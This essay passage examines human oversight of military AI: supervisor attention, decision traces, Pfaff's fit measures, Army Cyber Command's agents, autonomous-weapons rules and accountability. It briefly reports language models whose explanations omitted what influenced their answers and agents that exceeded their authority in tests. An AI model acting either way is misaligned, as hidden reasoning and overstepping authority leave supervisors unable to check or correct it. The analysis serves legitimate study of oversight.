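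In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs research at the US Army War College, adopts an argument from John Zerilli and colleagues that an AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Whether this holds depends on how far attention falls as reliability improves. If a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people catch four in five of its errors, 2 per cent of its decisions are uncaught errors. If a better machine is wrong 4 per cent of the time but its supervisors catch only one error in three, the figure rises to 2.7 per cent. If the machine's error rate falls to 2 per cent and its supervisors still catch one in three, the figure is 1.3 per cent, which is lower than with the original machine and its more attentive supervisors.

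To find out which case applies, someone has to measure how many errors supervisors catch, for example by planting false requests. Eight vehicles generate about 120 requests an hour, so if one request in fifty were planted, a six-hour shift would include about 14 of them. That is enough to notice a supervisor who approves everything, but it adds some work for a person who is already busy. The planted requests would have to be kept separate from the live vehicles so that a missed one did no harm.

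### What a decision trace can tell a supervisor

People can inspect a cognitive architecture's decisions, which supporters say makes it easier to oversee, but inspection may not reveal that a decision was based on a mistake. The reconnaissance drone's trace could correctly show that "truck 2 is a military truck, confirmed" triggered a rule about following military trucks, even though the truck belonged to a farmer. On that road, only 28 per cent of the detector's alarms were right.

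The supervisor needs the image, the detector's score and its recent error rate to check the belief itself. The rules don't contain these, so a designer has to choose to store them beside each fact. Without them, a neat trace may make the supervisor more likely to accept a false conclusion, because a chain of valid steps looks like evidence that the conclusion is true.

The number of decisions also makes oversight difficult. At 50 milliseconds a cycle, the agent completes 4,800 decision cycles between one request and the next, and the supervisor has 25 seconds to look at them. Someone has to write software that picks out the few that matter, and that software may leave out the one that went wrong. Belief-desire-intention agents are easier to review in this respect because their current intentions form a short list, with a stated condition for dropping each one.

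A language model's explanation is easy to read, but it may leave out what influenced the model's answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether reasoning models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about a quarter of the time. Both studies tested older models, so anyone who plans to rely on a current model's stated reasoning should repeat the tests on that model.

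The architecture's advantage is greatest after the mission, when an investigator can correct a bad rule and rerun the same inputs to see whether the drone behaves differently. The advantage is much smaller during the mission, when it depends on a good display and a supervisor with time to read it. Extra detail can even make people accept more bad advice, as happened in the transparency experiments with RoboLeader.

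### Pfaff's case for judging fit

People can check a machine's identification of a truck against the facts, since someone can eventually go and look. Pfaff argues that this kind of checking fails for plans and forecasts. A staff can't verify a plan before carrying it out, and the result may not show whether the plan was sound, because the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Finding an enemy's guns is a puzzle, while the enemy commander's intentions are a mystery.

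For mysteries, Pfaff wants to judge the whole arrangement of people, models, data and procedures by how well it fits its environment. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) describes soldiers whose software flags armoured vehicles as oddly spaced, too far apart for defence and too irregular for attack. The soldiers guess that the formation is a feint or protects something valuable nearby. They look for radio signals and supply trucks that would support either guess, and revise their view as reports come in. This is abductive reasoning, or inference to the most plausible explanation, and Pfaff thinks a command system should above all help people do it.

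He divides fit into three kinds and proposes measures for each:

- Representational fit is how well the system detects, organises and presents what matters. The measures include accuracy at the right level of detail, how well the system flags anomalies, how it shows uncertainty, and whether its data processing emits signals that an enemy could find.
- Inferential fit is how good its explanations are. People score rival hypotheses for plausibility, coherence, match to the situation, and usefulness as a guide to action.
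- Output and adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to good, timely decisions, and whether the system improves with feedback. Staffs would rescore everything in each cycle and watch the trend.

Representational fit is the most measurable, largely because its best measures are reliability measures. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. The drone's detector, with 190 correct alarms, 490 false ones and 10 missed trucks, scores:

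F1 = (2 × 190) ÷ (2 × 190 + 490 + 10) ≈ 0.43

A tester can calculate this measure only by knowing which trucks were military, the same ground truth that any reliability test requires. The measure also gives a missed truck and a false alarm equal weight, which would be wrong for many missions.

Inferential fit depends on human scores. Several officers could score the same hypotheses separately, but if they disagreed widely, the scores would mean little. The officers would also have to score the hypotheses before seeing which explanation the machine selected, or automation bias would affect the test meant to detect it. Pfaff concedes that the measure of usefulness may be subjective, because it depends on how much risk a commander will accept.

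The adaptive measures can't show whether a fit is good enough, because Pfaff defines that as a fit better than any competitor's, and a staff can't score the enemy's command system. Rising scores are also ambiguous, since the system may be learning about the enemy or the staff may be getting used to the system.

The same doubt applies to one of Pfaff's design standards, "cognitive resonance", a term he takes from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz. It measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the system's recommendations match what the decision-maker prefers and expects. A system that simply recommended whatever its commander already favored would score close to 1. Pfaff warns elsewhere in the monograph that trust based on experience can reinforce people's biases, so he presumably would not want resonance used alone.

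He also gives up on reliability too early. Nobody can verify a single forecast of enemy behaviour in advance, but a staff can score hundreds of them afterwards. About 80 of every 100 events that a system rated 80 per cent likely should have happened. Many intelligence judgements can be split into forecasts that a staff can score this way, such as that a convoy will cross the river before dawn. His objection is stronger for plans, because nobody sees how a rejected plan would have turned out, and because acting on a forecast can change what happens.

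His argument works best as an addition to reliability testing. It draws attention to what a model's accuracy score leaves out, such as whether the staff understood the uncertainty and changed their minds when they should have. The measures are still proposals, and a sensible next step would be for two independent teams to score the same exercise and see whether they agree.

### Does human judgement have an advantage?

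Pfaff writes that AI can augment but not replicate the human ability to form hypotheses from ambiguous cues. Gerras and Hill (2025), two of his colleagues at the Army War College, reject that kind of assumption. They say in the college's online journal War Room that US policy on keeping a human in the loop rests on a belief in human intuition that the evidence doesn't justify.

They separate three things that people call intuition. Metaphysical intuition, a special access to truth through the soul or God, can't be tested, so they rule it out as a basis for research policy. Evolutionary intuition, or gut feeling, is fast but full of biases, and the fact that machines didn't evolve is no evidence about what they can do.

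Expert intuition could help people oversee such systems, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters quickly match a new fire to ones they have seen, and often choose well. Paul Meehl found that even crude statistical formulas matched or beat clinicians' predictions. Gerras and Hill reconcile these results using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that experts become trustworthy when their environment is regular, they can practise repeatedly, and they get quick, clear feedback. War rarely meets any of these conditions, and people who make mistakes in it often die before they can learn from them.

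This is a good argument against treating a general's instinct as proof, but it is less convincing as an argument for machines, because a learning system also needs regularities and feedback. Meehl's formulas came from records in which the outcome was known. Gerras and Hill reply that newer methods let AI learn a task from few examples or none, but those methods don't show whether an unusual decision in an unusual war was right.

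Gerras and Hill attack only one of the reasons for human oversight, the belief that people perform better than machines. A reviewer who is worse than the machine on average can still be useful, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose a machine wrongly flags 50 vehicles in 1,000, and a mediocre reviewer rejects half of those false alarms. That removes 25 mistakes, but the reviewer may also reject some correct decisions. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Gerras and Hill ask for human superiority to be tested as a theory, which would be fair to both sides. The test should include humans and machines working together, since Gerras and Hill suspect that joining people to fast AI systems will cancel out whatever advantage people have.

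### Army Cyber Command's agents in 2026

The US Army's cyber headquarters is trying to settle such questions one task at a time. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. MeriTalk (2026) reports that by October the command had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents work on running, defending and attacking networks.

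The command manages the agents much as it manages people. Every agent has the same work role as a human, and the command trains it to that role's standard, according to Ceder, a reporter at Military Times. Each machine team has a daily check-in with a human team, which reviews its work and orders retraining when necessary. A governance board decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that all work still had a human in the loop.

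Granting autonomy by task is sound, because an agent that sorts log files well may be poor at blocking an intruder. A named board also leaves a record of who allowed what. The work roles borrowed from human staff are riskier, because a person who qualifies as an analyst usually has a good deal of common sense that nobody tested, and an agent that passes the same test may not. Retraining changes the agent, so the board should arguably treat an earlier approval as expired.

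Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or around 130 working days. If checking took as long as doing the work, a person would need 13 working days to check a tenth of what the agent did in two. So the human teams must be sampling the results or checking them in some faster way, but neither report describes how. Daily check-ins are also too slow to stop an agent that does damage in seconds, and some language-model agents exceeded their authority in tests this year.

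This will become more pressing with Project Griffin, for which the Army planned to award contracts in October. Its software would respond to intruders by itself within limits set by a human operator, who would exercise judgement almost entirely beforehand, when choosing those limits. Neither the command nor the reporters has given the agents' error rates or the number of tasks the board has refused. These figures would help outsiders tell whether the board is a real check.

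### The rules in December 2026

Directive 3000.09 is still the main US policy on autonomous weapons. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the January 2023 revision left its core unchanged. The 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request further instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link may not pick new targets itself.

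The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some types, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or overwhelming attack. Patriot would probably fall under that exemption. The directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise and no minimum time for a decision, so the supervisor with twelve vehicles would not breach it because of those numbers alone.

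The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 version is the latest whose terms are publicly known.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop but foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, but offers no guidelines for them. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that a human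 is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This assurance is stricter than the directive, which allows weapons without a human in the loop, but it is easier to withdraw than a written rule.

International rules are less settled. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention is a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons finished by the end of 2026.

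About 100 countries supported a proposal for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters). The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the failure to reach a binding agreement a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

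Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Countries have not yet agreed on a protocol under the convention with specific prohibitions and restrictions for these weapons. Before the conference, the experts' group had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal status.

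### Who answers for harm

Suppose one of the twelve vehicles is armed, and it sends a request to fire on a "military truck, confirmed". The supervisor has 20 seconds to decide and isn't shown the probability that the identification is correct. The supervisor approves the request, but the truck is carrying a family.

According to Devitt (2022), a supervisor is morally blameworthy only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene, and had real freedom to decide. A misinformed supervisor isn't to blame unless they kept themselves ignorant. Oversight requires nearly the same conditions, so a supervisor who can't oversee the machine can't fairly be blamed for what it does. In this case the supervisor could have refused, but the display hid the uncertainty and the workload made it hard to hesitate.

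Devitt expects the public to want to punish that person anyway. She calls such people "cooked apples", good soldiers whom an institution has put in an impossible position, and distinguishes them from "bad apples", who commit crimes deliberately. She draws on Neta Crawford's argument that armies tend to explain civilian deaths as accidents or individual failings, when many result from rules of engagement, procedures and training that someone chose.

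In the example, several people made such choices. A developer labelled a 28 per cent probability "confirmed". A planner gave one supervisor twelve vehicles. An official approved the system for use, and a commander sent it to a road with civilian traffic. Each could say that catching the problem was someone else's job.

The law fills some of this gap. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any machine. Commanders can be criminally responsible for war crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing. But a vehicle isn't a subordinate who can commit a crime, and a supervisor who made an honest mistake probably hasn't committed one. The June 2026 memorandum doesn't resolve this. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* summarizes the memorandum's accountability section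 as dealing with censorship, surveillance and privacy.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that under an instruction in force since 8 September, developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI wrote for them. A person must approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models they used. Holding developers accountable is fair because they can test code for a week before anyone runs it, whereas a supervisor with 20 seconds to decide has no comparable chance to check.

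Pfaff leaves the question open but identifies what makes it hard. Commanders who must answer for everything they should have known may avoid useful systems that they can't fully understand, but if they answer only for what they could know, a machine's opacity gives them a good excuse. A compromise would be to hold commanders responsible for what proper testing would have revealed. A commander who had the detector's error rate and ignored it would be responsible, as would one who never asked for it. If the service had never measured the rate, the official who approved the system without it would be responsible. This works only if somebody records, before the mission, who accepted the error rate and who decided that one person could watch twelve vehicles.
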